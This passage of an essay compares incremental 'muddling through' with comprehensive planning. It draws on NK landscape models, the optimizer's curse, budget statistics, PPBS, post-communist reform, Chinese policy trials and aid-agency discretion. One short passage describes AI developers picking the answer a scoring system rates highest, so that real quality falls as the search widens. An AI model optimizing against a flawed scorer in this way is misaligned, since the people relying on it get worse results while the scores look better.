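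The claims about repeated attempts and several decision-makers hold if policy areas don't conflict, or conflict only in certain ways. To see why, suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of finding an improvement, and officials always recognise and keep improvements. After five attempts, they have an 83 per cent chance of having found at least one. Three teams that each try once, separately, have a 66 per cent chance.

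Both claims are wrong under other kinds of conflict, which Bendor considered just as realistic. Suppose a country has two districts. The housing ministry wants new homes close to jobs, so it approves them wherever the factories are. The environment ministry wants factories away from homes, so it moves the industrial permits to the other district. The housing ministry then approves homes there. Each step makes sense to the ministry that takes it, but the two never settle on an arrangement, and extra attempts only add more moves.

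Jonathan Bendor of Stanford Graduate School of Business found that the supposed advantage of local search disappears in many plausible settings. He still recommends it as a practical tool because he thinks that judging something radically different from the status quo is bound to involve a lot of error, and that new options are easier to design if they resemble existing ones. The finding and the recommendation are compatible because local search helps if officials judge nearby options much more accurately and there is a good one to find, and neither condition is guaranteed.

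### A pension reform with twenty choices

Suppose a pension reform consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, such as whether to raise the retirement age and whether to link payments to prices. The reform then has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions. An official who changes one choice at a time can move directly from any version to only 20 others, called its neighbours.

If the choices don't interact, the official loses nothing by working this way. Each choice adds or subtracts the same amount regardless of the others, so the official can test them one by one and keep the better setting each time. Twenty choices with two settings each give about a million possible versions, and the official can find the best one with twenty comparisons.

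Choices often do interact. Raising the retirement age may save money only if disability benefits don't rise to match. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, worked out the extreme case, in which changing any one choice alters the effect of all the others at random. They were studying how genes and proteins evolve, and they pictured the possible versions as a landscape in which better versions stand higher and each local optimum is a peak. When the heights are random, a version and its 20 neighbours are equally likely to be the highest of the 21, so the chance that any version is a peak is 1/21. The expected number of peaks is

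2²⁰ / 21 ≈ 49,932.

An official who starts from a random point and accepts improvements as they turn up will reach one of these peaks after about four changes and then stop. Only a tiny fraction of the peaks can be reached from any one starting point, so the outcome depends heavily on where the country began.

It helps if officials can change several choices at once, but the effort required grows quickly with the number of choices they change. The next table applies Kauffman and Levin's formula to this case.

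| Most choices changed in one step | Other versions to compare | Expected local optima |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 49,932 |
| 2 | 210 | 4,970 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 776 |
| 5 | 21,699 | 48 |
| 10 | 616,665 | 1.7 |

An official stuck on an average peak still has a version that beats about 95 per cent of all versions, because a peak is the highest of 21 random values. But nearly 48,000 versions are better, and an official who changes one choice at a time can't see any of them.

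The extreme case had some success in biology. An antibody improves through mutations to a stretch of DNA that has about 1,000 one-step neighbours. The theory predicts at most about ten improvements, and Kauffman and Levin cited data showing six to eight. Policy research has no comparable test, since nobody has measured the number of local optima in, for example, a pension system.

Real policies presumably fall between no interaction and total interaction. The NK model covers this range. N is the number of choices, and K is the number of other choices that affect what each one contributes. Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, proved results for small K and illustrated them with simulations. One simulation, with 256 choices that each depended on one neighbour, had about 70 trillion local optima. Yet a typical local optimum differed from the best combination in only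 40 to 75 choices, while two combinations picked at random differ in about 128. So even a little interaction creates a huge number of local optima where an official can get stuck, but an official who gets stuck will usually have most of the choices right.

Daniel Levinthal brought these landscapes into the study of organisations with *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes* (1997). In his model, a firm's form at its founding has a lasting effect because its starting position influences which peak it finds. When the environment changes, firms whose parts depend heavily on one another fail at high rates, and the survivors have usually reoriented successfully on a large scale. Firms whose parts are loosely connected can survive through local adjustment. Marengo, Settepanella and Valente (2023) summarise Levinthal's result as showing that local adaptation leads to the closest peak, which may be very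 far from the best. A government might therefore be able to adjust its library hours gradually but need to redesign its health insurance all at once.

Searchers can also mix the two methods. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) models each new attempt to break a record as either a radical reset or a small refinement of the current best, with a single number setting how often resets happen. This simple model reproduces the patterns the study found in real records. In *The Value of Moderate Obsession*, simulated firms do best on rugged landscapes when they combine local search with a moderate commitment to a fixed direction. A planner who pursues a distant goal through small steps would search in much the same way.

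Another possibility is to start with part of the problem. *Dealing with complexity* (2015) describes how Team New Zealand designed a yacht for the America's Cup. The hull, keel, mast and sails all affect one another, but the designers began with only the hull and very simple variations of the keel, and widened the search later.

### When several parties search at once

Lindblom expected many parties, each pursuing its own interests, to find good policies between them. Bendor and Moe (1985), in *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics*, built a simulation to study this. A consumer protection agency enforces rules that help consumers and cost businesses money. A legislature of 101 members, who care only about re-election, changes the agency's budget by up to 10 per cent each period. A member who moved towards a larger budget last period moves further that way if support from consumers and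 businesses rose, and turns back if it fell. The agency adjusts its efficiency by the same kind of rule.

Nobody in the simulation knows what level of enforcement would be best for society, but the researcher does. If *e* is the amount of enforcement, consumers gain *k*₁*e* − *k*₂*e*² and businesses lose *k*₃*e*². Leaving taxes aside, the difference is largest when

*e* = *k*₁ / 2(*k*₂ + *k*₃).

In a model, but not in a real legislature, a researcher can compare this level with the one the parties reach by trial and error, then make one group better at rewarding legislators and see how far the outcome moves.

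Models of divided search give mixed support to Lindblom's optimism. In *Decentralization and the Search for Policy Solutions*, Kollman, Miller and Page (2000) studied federations whose members try policies in parallel and combine what they learn. As problems get harder, the benefit of this approach first grows, then shrinks. In *Division of Labor, Organizational Coordination and Market Mechanisms in Collective Problem-Solving*, Marengo and Dosi found that when the parts of a problem depend on one another in complex ways, a decentralised system is very unlikely ever to produce the best solution.

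Dividing a problem can still beat ordinary local search. Chanda and Yayavaram (2020), in *An Algorithm to find Superior Fitness on NK Landscapes under High Complexity*, sorted the choices into clusters and accepted a change if it improved its own cluster. On highly interdependent landscapes, this found better versions than earlier methods had. They named the algorithm "muddling through" in memory of Lindblom, and it resembles a government in which each agency judges a change by its own results. But it works because it lets the search reach distant versions, so its success is weak support for staying close to the status quo.

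Each party also makes the results harder for the others to interpret. Knott, Miller and Verkuilen (2003), in *Adaptive incrementalism and complexity*, designed an experiment around this problem. People played a Cournot duopoly, a game in which two firms each choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Lindblom used a similar example in 1965. The players knew about each other's decisions only from the history of their interaction. The experimenters varied the risk of a bad decision and the uncertainty about where a course of action would lead, because earlier writers on incrementalism had often left "complexity" and "limited information" vague.

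Such players can misjudge their own moves when others move at the same time. Suppose two firms each make 30 units at no cost, and the price is £120 minus their total output. Each earns £1,800. If one firm raises its output to 35 while the other goes to 40, the first firm's profit drops to £1,575, and a manager who judges by profit alone would conclude that the increase was a mistake. If the rival had stayed at 30, the same increase would have raised the first firm's profit to £1,925. Lindblom's official who watches what happens after each step faces the same difficulty whenever other parties are also taking steps.

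### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

The landscape calculations assume that an official can measure the value of every version exactly. Real planners have to estimate, and choosing among estimates creates a bias.

Suppose all the versions of the pension reform are equally good, but each estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The version that looks best is then the one with the largest positive error. On average, the planner overrates it by σ × *m*, where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution and *n* is the number of versions. For 20 versions *m* is about 1.9, and for a million it is about 4.9. If σ is £1 billion a year, a planner who compares 20 versions will overestimate the benefit of the chosen one by an average of about £1.9 billion a year, and one who compares a million will overestimate it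 by about £4.9 billion.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 article and illustrated it with three options whose true values are equally spaced. A mistake in their simulation made the curse look too mild. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the average disappointment as 0.54 standard deviations, rather than 0.22, when the options are one standard deviation apart. The disappointment shrinks as the options move further apart, because a lucky error is then less likely to determine which option is chosen.

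Auctions produce a closely related problem, the winner's curse, because the highest bid tends to come from whoever has overestimated the most. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) collects some figures. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, but groups of six or seven lost money. When oil companies bid for leases on Alaska's North Slope in 1969, the winning bids totalled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. (The gap alone doesn't prove that the winners overpaid, since some may have had better geologists.)

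The curse gives Lindblom less support than it seems to, because a planner who surveys everything will be the most disappointed but may still have chosen well. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimated value from regret, the loss from failing to pick the best option. It shows that the right correction depends on which of these the decision-maker cares about.

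Suppose the pension reform has total interaction, and the true values of its versions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An average local optimum is then about 1.9 above the mean, and the best version is about 4.9 above it. If the comprehensive planner's errors are as large as the real differences between versions, the planner's favourite will look 6.9 above the mean but turn out to be only 3.4 above it. This is still far better than the local optimum.

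If the planner's errors are *s* times as large as the real differences, the favourite's true value averages 4.9 / √(1 + *s*²). It falls below 1.9 only when *s* is more than about 2.4, and this comparison favours the local official because it assumes the official makes no errors. Error is therefore a weak argument for small steps unless errors are much larger for distant options than for near ones. That is plausible for something like abolishing the state pension, but much less so for copying a neighbouring country's scheme.

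Independent errors are also the least harmful kind. If one faulty assumption affects all the estimates, a wide search will find the options it overrates most. *Decision System Engineering* mentions an AI example in which developers generate many answers and keep the one that a scoring system rates highest. As the number of answers grows, the chosen answer's score keeps rising, but its real quality peaks and then falls. This can't happen with the independent normal errors in the pension example, where a wider search always raises the expected true value a little. A superhuman planner that searched very widely with a slightly wrong picture of what people want could do worse than one that searched less.

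### Discounting what looks too good

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what such options usually achieve. If the true gains from reforms have a mean of *M* and a standard deviation of τ, and an estimate's error has a standard deviation of σ, the corrected estimate is

*M* + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − *M*).

Suppose past pension reforms gained nothing on average, with a standard deviation of £3 billion. The ministry's economists expect a radical reform to gain £10 billion, with an error of £6 billion, and a modest one to gain £4 billion, with an error of £1 billion. The formula keeps a fifth of the radical estimate and nine-tenths of the modest one, which leaves £2 billion and £3.6 billion, so the ministry should choose the modest reform. But if better evidence halved the error on the radical reform without changing the estimate, its corrected figure would rise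 to £5 billion, and the ministry should choose it instead.

This is the most convincing formal argument for small steps, partly because it shows when to abandon them. If all the estimates were equally uncertain, shrinking them would lower the ministry's expectations but would not change which option it chose.

The correction works well where there are many earlier results to learn from. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a version for Meta, which tests product changes in randomised experiments and launches those that look best. Their method uses data to estimate how large effects usually are, then adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In simulations and in tests at Meta, it reduced the bias more than existing methods. A pensions ministry has perhaps only a few dozen comparable reforms from other countries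 to learn from, so its choice of *M* and τ will be partly guesswork.

### What more computing can and can't fix

More computing mainly helps with search. A computer that evaluates one version in a thousandth of a second can check every version of the 20-choice reform in under 18 minutes, without getting stuck at any of the 49,932 local optima. But each additional choice doubles the number of versions. With 60 choices, the same computer would take more than 36 million years.

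Understanding how the choices interact can save far more time than using a faster machine. In Durrett and Limic's landscape with 256 choices and 70 trillion local optima, each choice interacts only with the ones beside it. A program that uses this structure can work along the chain and find the best version in about 2,000 simple calculations. An AI that was very good at discovering which parts of a policy depend on one another could search sensibly among more reforms than any ministry could list, although planning under uncertainty brings its own computational difficulties.

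All of these calculations start from values that someone has to supply. Searching faster does not reduce σ. Averaging a hundred independent trials of equal quality would cut a £6 billion error to £0.6 billion, but running the same economic model a hundred times would only repeat its mistakes. It may take a real trial to show how employers will react to a pension reform, as it may for firms facing an untried tax.

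Learning from trials can fail even when everyone has enough computing power. Callander (2008), in *Searching for Good Policies*, modelled voters who don't know which policies produce which outcomes and can learn only by electing someone to try them. They often find good policies, but they can get stuck with a bad one. Impatient voters bear the risk of an experiment and place little value on what they might later learn from it, so at some point they prefer a known poor result to a gamble on a better one.

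## The record of comprehensive plans and gradual reform in government

Callander modelled voters, but researchers have also studied the policies of real governments, some made in small steps and some on an enormous scale. Evidence that governments habitually take small steps doesn't prove that small steps work. Congress may change a budget by 3 per cent because officials have learned that this is wise, or because nobody could win agreement for anything larger.

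### Small changes and sudden jumps in budgets

In 1966 Otto Davis, Michael Dempster and Aaron Wildavsky published the first statistical test of incrementalism, a study of the budget requests and appropriations of 56 US agencies outside defence from 1947 to 1963. They tried to reproduce the figures with very simple rules. In the simplest pair, an agency asks for a fixed percentage of what it received the year before, and Congress grants a fixed percentage of the request, with a random error each time. If an agency always asks for 110 per cent of last year's money and gets 95 per cent of its request, its budget grows by 4.5 per cent a year. Rules like these, with percentages that stayed the same for years at a time, closely fitted the figures for most of the agencies.

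A close statistical fit between agencies' requests and their appropriations does not show that Congress's changes are small relative to yearly growth. Suppose an agency's requests rise steadily from $100 million to $200 million over 17 years, and Congress adds or subtracts a random amount, typically about $8 million. The requests would explain about 94 per cent of the variation in appropriations, even though Congress's typical change would be larger than the average yearly increase in requests, $6.25 million. John Wanat similarly showed in 1974 that randomly generated appropriations could match requests about as well as the real ones did. An agency's overall budget can also look stable while money shifts substantially among its programmes, as Peter Natchez and Irvin Bupp found at the Atomic Energy Commission.

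Later researchers looked at how often changes of each size occur. Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, began with what a purely incremental process should produce. If *P*ₜ is this year's policy, then

*P*ₜ = *P*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ,

where *e*ₜ is an adjustment that outsiders can treat as random. Many separate influences go into each adjustment, and the central limit theorem, a basic result in statistics, says that the sum of many such influences roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If budgets also grow with the economy, the yearly percentage changes should form a bell curve around a constant rate, which for the typical American programme has been about 4 per cent since 1947.

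Jones and Baumgartner found that yearly changes in US federal spending categories from 1947 to 2003, adjusted for inflation, included far more tiny changes and far more huge ones than a bell curve would predict. A few extreme increases raised the standard deviation of the raw figures to 343 percentage points, but a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 was enough for comparison with the rest. On that curve, an increase 100 points above the average would occur about once in 2,300 observations. Other researchers found the same pattern in British and German national budgets, Danish local budgets and the spending of Texas school districts.

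Jones and Baumgartner attribute the shape to limited attention. Officials receive more information than they can use, so they ignore most of it until something forces an issue on them, and then they may react strongly. For example, American policymakers had plenty of signs of trouble at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but treated them as irrelevant before the news media published photographs of prisoner abuse. The result is long periods of near-stability broken by bursts of rapid change, a pattern political scientists call punctuated equilibrium.

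They regard incrementalism as thoroughly discredited, which seems too strong. They had to pool many spending categories because each one's history is short, and pooling can produce this shape by itself. Suppose the changes in nine out of ten budget lines follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the changes in the tenth follow one with a standard deviation of 40. Every line is then incremental by their definition, but the pooled figures have a kurtosis of about 23, against 3 for a single bell curve. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values. Pooling can't account for a jump of several hundred per cent in one category, but it could account for part of the pattern.

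The evidence also counts against comprehensive planning. Jones and Baumgartner show that an official who sensibly weighed all the available indicators, with no single one dominating, would also produce a bell curve. So neither Lindblom's steady adjuster nor a well-informed planner seems to have produced these budgets.

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) extended the comparison to many Western democracies and found that budget changes follow a power function in both parliamentary and presidential systems. Under such a function, doubling the size of a change might make it four times rarer, however large it already is. On a bell curve, changes beyond four standard deviations are about 700 times rarer than changes beyond two. In most countries increases were more punctuated than cuts, and local governments were less punctuated than national ones.

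Small and large changes in US government spending seem to have alternated over two centuries. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, studied spending from 1791 to 2010 and found three periods of purely incremental growth, separated by wars or economic collapses. Incremental growth can still add up, since a programme that grows 4 per cent a year becomes nine times as large in 56 years. The record supports Etzioni's view that small changes follow from earlier large ones, but it gives no sign that anyone planned the large ones comprehensively.

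All of this evidence shows what governments do, not whether they chose well. A spending jump after a disaster may be an overreaction or a correction that officials should have made ten years earlier, and the budget figures look the same in both cases.

### Planning a whole government's spending

In August 1965 President Johnson told federal departments and agencies to adopt the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS), which Charles Hitch had set up as comptroller of Robert McNamara's Defense Department. A few years before he set it up, Hitch had warned at RAND that an analyst's special competence shrinks at each higher level of decision.

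Economists had been asking for what amounted to comprehensive planning of the budget, with no final decision until officials could consider every claim on it. Lindblom listed their standards in 1961, drawing on a book by the economist Arthur Smithies. Lindblom complained that reformers treated each departure from these standards as a defect without showing that it led to worse decisions. In his view, they had taken their idea of rational choice from small problems and assumed that it suited large ones.

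Havens had worked for ten years in the Bureau of the Budget and its successor, the Office of Management and Budget, before writing *Looking Back at PPBS* (1977). Under the new system, Havens writes, each agency had to produce a five-year plan and update it every year. It also had to prepare issue papers on the main policy alternatives, and officials were supposed to make the real decisions from these. Then it had to translate the plan's first year into the accounts that Congress used. A plan to reduce road deaths, for instance, might combine money for highways, police and hospitals, and someone would have to divide that money among the separate accounts before Congress could vote on it.

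The Office of Management and Budget dropped the main requirements of the Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS) in June 1971. Aaron Wildavsky had argued two years earlier that PPBS was harming policy analysis by making it compulsory everywhere. He thought the Pentagon had been a special case, because a small group of able people at RAND had already spent years studying its problems. Most other agencies had few such people and little theory to connect their spending with results. They produced masses of figures and documents that nobody used, which took time their analysts could have spent on narrower studies. By the mid-1970s he had concluded that PPBS had failed everywhere, because nobody knew how to do what it required. He also thought that comparing all programmes at once would sharpen political conflict, because it would reopen settlements reached one at a time.

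In the RAND paper *Program Analysis Revisited*, Novick (1971) maintained that programme budgeting improved decisions on major issues. But he called recruiting and training analysts the largest problem in applying it, and said managers seldom asked for analytical studies except in a crisis.

Havens answered the critics by separating the paperwork of PPBS from the analysis, and he accepted most of their complaints about the paperwork. The government had introduced PPBS without enough planning and never properly connected it to the existing budget process. The analysts often shut out the ordinary budget staff, implying that they should stick to routine accounting, and so lost the help of the people who knew how agencies got and spent their money. But after the instructions lapsed, budget staff kept asking agencies about costs, benefits and effects in later years as part of their regular work.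 Congress added its own requirement for five-year projections in the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. Havens thought PPBS became effective around the time people stopped treating it as special.

The Defense Department also kept its version for decades, although in 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended replacing it. Its long use there shows that a government can run such a system, at least where one department controls most of the relevant spending and has many analysts.

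Havens is convincing about what survived of PPBS, but he offered no measurements of whether the surviving analysis led to better programmes. The experiment can't show this either, because the government spread PPBS so widely that no comparable group of agencies carried on as before. The experiment is stronger evidence of what a government can carry out. A president's order and six years of work did not get federal agencies to decide their budgets by comprehensive comparison. The practice that lasted was closer to Schultze's more modest idea of putting better facts into the bargaining.

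A superhuman analyst would have solved Novick's staffing problem and perhaps Wildavsky's shortage of theory. It would have helped less with another problem Havens mentions, that people often disagree about which effects of a programme are costs and which are benefits. The wages of workers who build a dam are a cost to the Treasury, but their member of Congress may see those wages as the reason to build it.

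### Russia, China and the speed of reform

The largest test of rapid against gradual change came when communist countries moved towards market economies. In January 1992 Russia's government freed most prices at once. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold that year, and by mid-1994 the government had privatised most of industry. Output fell by roughly 40 per cent between 1990 and 1998. China began its reforms in 1978, kept much of its planned economy for years, and grew by nearly 10 per cent a year for three decades.

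Dual-track pricing, one of China's methods, shows how gradual reform can avoid making enemies. Suppose a steel mill must sell the state 100 tonnes a year at a fixed low price and can sell the rest at the market price. Factories that depend on cheap steel still get it, and the mill has a reason to produce more. If output starts at 100 tonnes and grows 10 per cent a year while the quota stays fixed, the planned share falls to 39 per cent after ten years, without anyone having to abolish the plan or compensate those who relied on it.

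The Soviet Union had also tried partial reform in the late 1980s, with bad results. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1992 how this could happen. If private firms may offer any price for timber while state factories may pay only the official one, sawmills will sell to the private firms, and a factory that builds railway wagons may get no timber even though it would put the timber to more valuable use. China's quotas prevented this as long as the state could enforce deliveries, an ability the Soviet state was losing. Whether partial reform helped or did damage could therefore depend on how strong the government was.

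China and Russia differed in many ways besides the pace of reform. Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that China's success owed more to its economic structure than to its gradualism. About 70 per cent of Chinese workers were in agriculture when reform began, compared with about 14 per cent in Russia. Chinese farmers could move into new factories and become much more productive without anyone closing an old one, while Russia had to move people out of state industries that already employed most of the workforce. Russia had also just lost its empire and many of its trading links, and it inherited severe shortages and a nearly bankrupt treasury. China had none of these problems, and it had investors in Hong Kong and Taiwan who knew the country.

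"Gradual" does not describe China perfectly either. Nearly all of its rural households had moved from collective to family farming by the end of 1983, about five years after a few villages began the change. This transformed the lives of hundreds of millions of people. Lindblom could describe it as a quick series of small steps, while his critics could call it a large reform that followed a successful trial.

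Studies of many countries can allow for some of these differences, but they have reached conflicting results:

| Study | Finding |
|---|---|
| De Melo, Denizer and Gelb (1996) | Countries that freed their economies further had better growth and lower inflation |
| Heybey and Murrell (1999) | Speed of liberalisation had little measurable effect on early growth, and growth itself influenced policy |
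| Popov (2000) | Starting conditions and strong institutions explained performance better than speed did |
| Godoy and Stiglitz (2006) | Faster privatisation went with slower growth |
| Havrylyshyn, Meng and Tupy (2016) | After 25 years, countries that had reformed early and fast had grown more and were freer |

Some of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things, and a country can reform quickly in one area and slowly in another. Poland freed most prices in January 1990 but took many years to sell its large state firms, and it recovered its 1989 level of output sooner than any other country in the region. An average "speed of reform" would hide this combination, which may have mattered.

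The more serious difficulty is that governments chose how fast to reform. Countries close to western Europe, with a real prospect of joining the European Union and broad public support for leaving communism behind, tended to reform early, and they would probably have done fairly well at any speed. With fewer than thirty countries to study, statisticians can't adjust for all these differences at once. Unlike the budget figures, these studies are evidence about what works, but they don't settle whether fast or gradual reform is better in general. They give more support to a narrower conclusion, that the state's ability to enforce its own rules matters under either approach.

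### What Beijing learned from its trials

China's use of local trials is better documented than the effects of its overall pace of reform. The central government usually tests a policy in a few places, sometimes in several rounds, before extending it nationwide. Officials call this going "from point to surface." The Communist Party began working this way in the 1940s, when it was too weak to carry out land reform everywhere at once and adapted the policy as it spread. Deng Xiaoping and Chen Yun later made such trials a regular part of economic reform.

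In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments that 98 central ministries and commissions started between 1980 and 2020. These included trials of carbon trading and insurance against farming disasters. This comes close to Lindblom's method on a national scale, except that a powerful central government chooses the trials and decides what to copy. If governments learn what works by taking small steps, China should have learned a great deal.

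Wang and Yang found that China's government learned less from its policy trials than one would expect from their number. In more than 80 per cent of the experiments, the trial sites were richer than the places left out. Officials knew that sites should be representative, because the central body that oversees many key experiments had called for this. Wang and Yang trace nearly half of the bias towards richer sites to career incentives and patronage. Local leaders with good chances of promotion were keener to take part, and ministers' political connections affected which places they chose.

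Suppose an insurance scheme raises farm incomes by 6 per cent in rich counties and 2 per cent in poor ones, and half the country's counties are rich and half are poor. A trial in eight rich counties and two poor ones would show an average gain of 5.2 per cent, overstating the 4 per cent average gain across the whole country.

Local officials also tried harder during the trials. They spent almost 5 per cent more on the policy area being tested, and those with the most to gain from promotion increased spending most. To avoid mistaking a county's general prosperity for extra effort, Wang and Yang used a triple-differences method, which compares changes across places, times and areas of spending. Officials did not increase spending in this way when the policy went national.

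The central government did not fully allow for either problem. Wang and Yang show this using trial sites that had good luck unrelated to the policy, such as an unexpected windfall from land sales. The government was more likely to adopt policies whose trial sites had been lucky. After adoption, places that resembled the trial sites benefited most. The published version, Wang and Yang (2025), keeps all three findings and describes the central government as "not fully sophisticated" in interpreting its own results.

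This weakens the idea that small steps correct themselves. Lindblom's official learns by watching what happens, but here the careers of the people being watched depended on what the observer saw. A better analyst in Beijing could have corrected for the choice of rich counties for the trials, because income figures are available. Correcting for local leaders' extra effort is harder, because a leader who knows how the analyst detects extra spending can help the trial in another way.

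Wang and Yang did not compare China with a similar country that held no trials, so their study can't show how much China gained from its trials. Even a biased trial can reveal that a policy is unworkable. Officials usually stop extending a failed experiment without openly cancelling it. Not extending these experiments probably saved the country from some bad national policies that are now forgotten.

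### Discretion in foreign aid

Aid agencies face a similar choice between planning at headquarters and letting field staff adapt. For *Navigation by Judgment* (2018), the political scientist Dan Honig assembled ratings of more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies. He compared agencies that gave field staff more freedom with those that gave less, and examined how their results changed as countries became less predictable. He measured predictability mainly by the fragility of the state.

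Agencies mostly rate their own projects, and some grade more generously than others, so comparing their average ratings would mean little. Honig's design partly avoids this problem by comparing how much each agency's ratings fall between stable and fragile countries. Suppose a tightly controlled agency rates its projects 4.8 out of 6 in stable countries and 4.0 in fragile ones, while a looser agency gives 4.4 and 4.2. The first agency's higher ratings in stable countries may come from generous grading. But if each agency grades the same way everywhere, generosity can't explain why the first agency's ratings fall by 0.8 and the second's by only 0.2.

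In the real data, the performance of tightly controlled agencies did fall more as conditions became less predictable. Discretion was also more useful for work whose results headquarters couldn't easily check. Someone in Washington can count the kilometres of a new road, but counting training sessions is a poor way to judge whether a finance ministry has become more competent. Targets for such work push field staff towards whatever they can count. Honig supplemented the statistics with eight case studies of American and British projects in Liberia and South Africa.

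Nine agencies is a small sample, and those that allow more discretion may differ in other ways, such as by attracting better staff. Ratings may also be too high where nobody can check the results, which is where discretion seemed to help most. Still, studies inside governments have found similar patterns. In a 2018 study of about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria, Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger found that organisations which gave their officials more autonomy completed more of their projects, while those with more monitoring and incentives completed fewer.

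The best evidence comes from a randomised trial that Oriana Bandiera and colleagues ran with the government of Punjab in Pakistan and about 600 officials who bought ordinary supplies for public offices. Shifting authority to some of the officials from the auditors who checked their purchases reduced the prices those officials paid by 9 per cent without lowering quality. The effect was larger where auditors tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. However, the trial tested a narrow task, and buying stationery is much simpler than reforming a ministry.

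For reforms on that scale, Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock proposed problem-driven iterative adaptation in 2013. They had noticed that poor countries often adopt laws and offices that look like those of rich countries but don't perform the same functions. In their approach, local people choose a problem that matters to them, get permission from leaders to try unfamiliar solutions, and make small attempts with quick feedback. They involve many people from the start so that someone can carry out whatever works. The approach is close to Lindblom's branch method, with more emphasis on getting permission and building skills along the way.

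The evidence for problem-driven adaptation is weaker than its popularity among aid workers might suggest. In 2015 Andrews examined 30 successful public reforms from a collection at Princeton, asking whether each looked more like problem-driven adaptation or like a strong leader carrying out a ready-made solution. Most of the evidence favoured adaptation, but Andrews thought both routes could succeed. Since every case was a success, the study can't show how often either route fails. If 20 of 40 adaptive reforms succeeded, and all 10 planned ones did, a survey of successes would include twice as many adaptive reforms as planned ones, even though planning had the higher success rate.

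Honig's findings are also about who decides, not how large each change is. A manager in Monrovia with plenty of discretion might use it to replace a project with a completely different one. The aid evidence supports keeping decisions near the people who can see the results, particularly when those results are hard to report. Better analysis at headquarters would reduce the advantage of local decisions only to the extent that the relevant facts reached headquarters.

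### Rules that nobody removes

Small steps have a joint effect, but most studies judge them one at a time. *A Complexity-Capacity Paradox* (Knill, Adam and colleagues, 2018) defines policy accumulation as states adopting new rules without abolishing others. *When policies pile up* (Goltings, 2026), an article for the European Research Council on Christoph Knill's work, describes governments that keep adding laws and programmes but rarely remove old ones.

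Lindblom expected officials to correct a disappointing measure with the next one. In practice, it is often easier to add to a failed measure than to repeal it. Abolishing a subsidy that doesn't work upsets everyone who receives it, while adding a condition or a second subsidy upsets far fewer people. A government can therefore respond to every failed measure without repealing any of them.

The burden can grow faster than the number of rules. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might conflict. If a government starts with ten rules, adds three a year and removes none, it has 40 after ten years, and they form 780 pairs. Most pairs won't interact, but an official has to know which ones do. In terms of the landscape models, each new rule may link choices that used to be separate and so create more local optima where later reformers can get stuck.

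Adam and colleagues identify three problems. Agencies have more policies to carry out, legislators need to understand more before they can debate a change properly, and scientists find it harder to explain what any one policy does. The third makes incrementalism harder, since it depends on learning from results. If 40 measures affect the same river, for example, it is hard to tell which ones made the water cleaner.

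They think political fragmentation makes incrementalism more valuable than ever because large agreements are harder to reach, even though small agreements also produce the accumulation. Adam, Hurka and colleagues observe in *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* that accumulation often reflects progress, as when a government starts to regulate a pollutant that people once ignored. They see it as a consequence of democracies responding to what citizens ask for.

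An AI could read the whole rulebook and find rules that conflict or no longer do anything. But people who benefit from a useless rule would still defend it. And if officials used AI to write and administer rules more cheaply, they might feel less need to remove any.

### Who chooses the bold plan

Selection bias affects nearly all of this evidence, though not always in the same direction. Governments often attempt sweeping reform when things are already going badly. Suppose there are ten countries in crisis and ten calm ones, and rapid reform adds one percentage point to annual growth in all of them. Countries in crisis shrink by 6 per cent a year with gradual reform and 5 per cent with rapid reform, while calm countries grow by 2 per cent with gradual reform and 3 per cent with rapid reform. If eight of the countries in crisis but only two of the calm ones choose rapid reform, the rapid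 reformers shrink by an average of 3.4 per cent a year while the gradual reformers grow by 0.4 per cent, even though rapid reform raised growth in every country that chose it.

The rapid reformers then shrink by 3.4 per cent a year on average, and the gradual reformers grow by 0.4 per cent. Gradual reform looks better by 3.8 percentage points, although it is worse everywhere. If the calm countries had been the rapid reformers, as those with good prospects of joining the European Union often were, the comparison would have exaggerated the benefits of speed instead.

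Records of failure are uneven too. Historians write about collapsed five-year plans, but few notice a pilot scheme in one county that officials quietly stopped extending. That makes small steps look more reliable than they are. But a gradual policy that prevents a disaster leaves little to record, and a large programme that succeeds can become so ordinary that people forget how drastic it once seemed.

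Some governments have avoided the problem by choosing at random which places go first. When Mexico introduced Progresa, which paid poor rural families to keep their children in school and take them to clinics, it randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998. The other 186 joined about a year and a half later, so until then researchers could compare similar villages with and without the programme. Economists had designed the programme as a whole, and the government introduced it in stages. Site selection also varies with who runs the trials. Wang and Yang cite research that found little bias towards favourable places in cash-transfer and microcredit trials by two organisations that specialise in randomised experiments.

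Nobody could have randomly assigned the formerly communist countries to rapid or gradual reform. Each had one government and one chance to leave central planning, and the conditions that shaped its choice also shaped what happened afterwards. A far better analyst could learn more from their records but could not observe how Russia would have fared under the policy it did not choose.

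## Whether superhuman analysis could make comprehensive planning feasible

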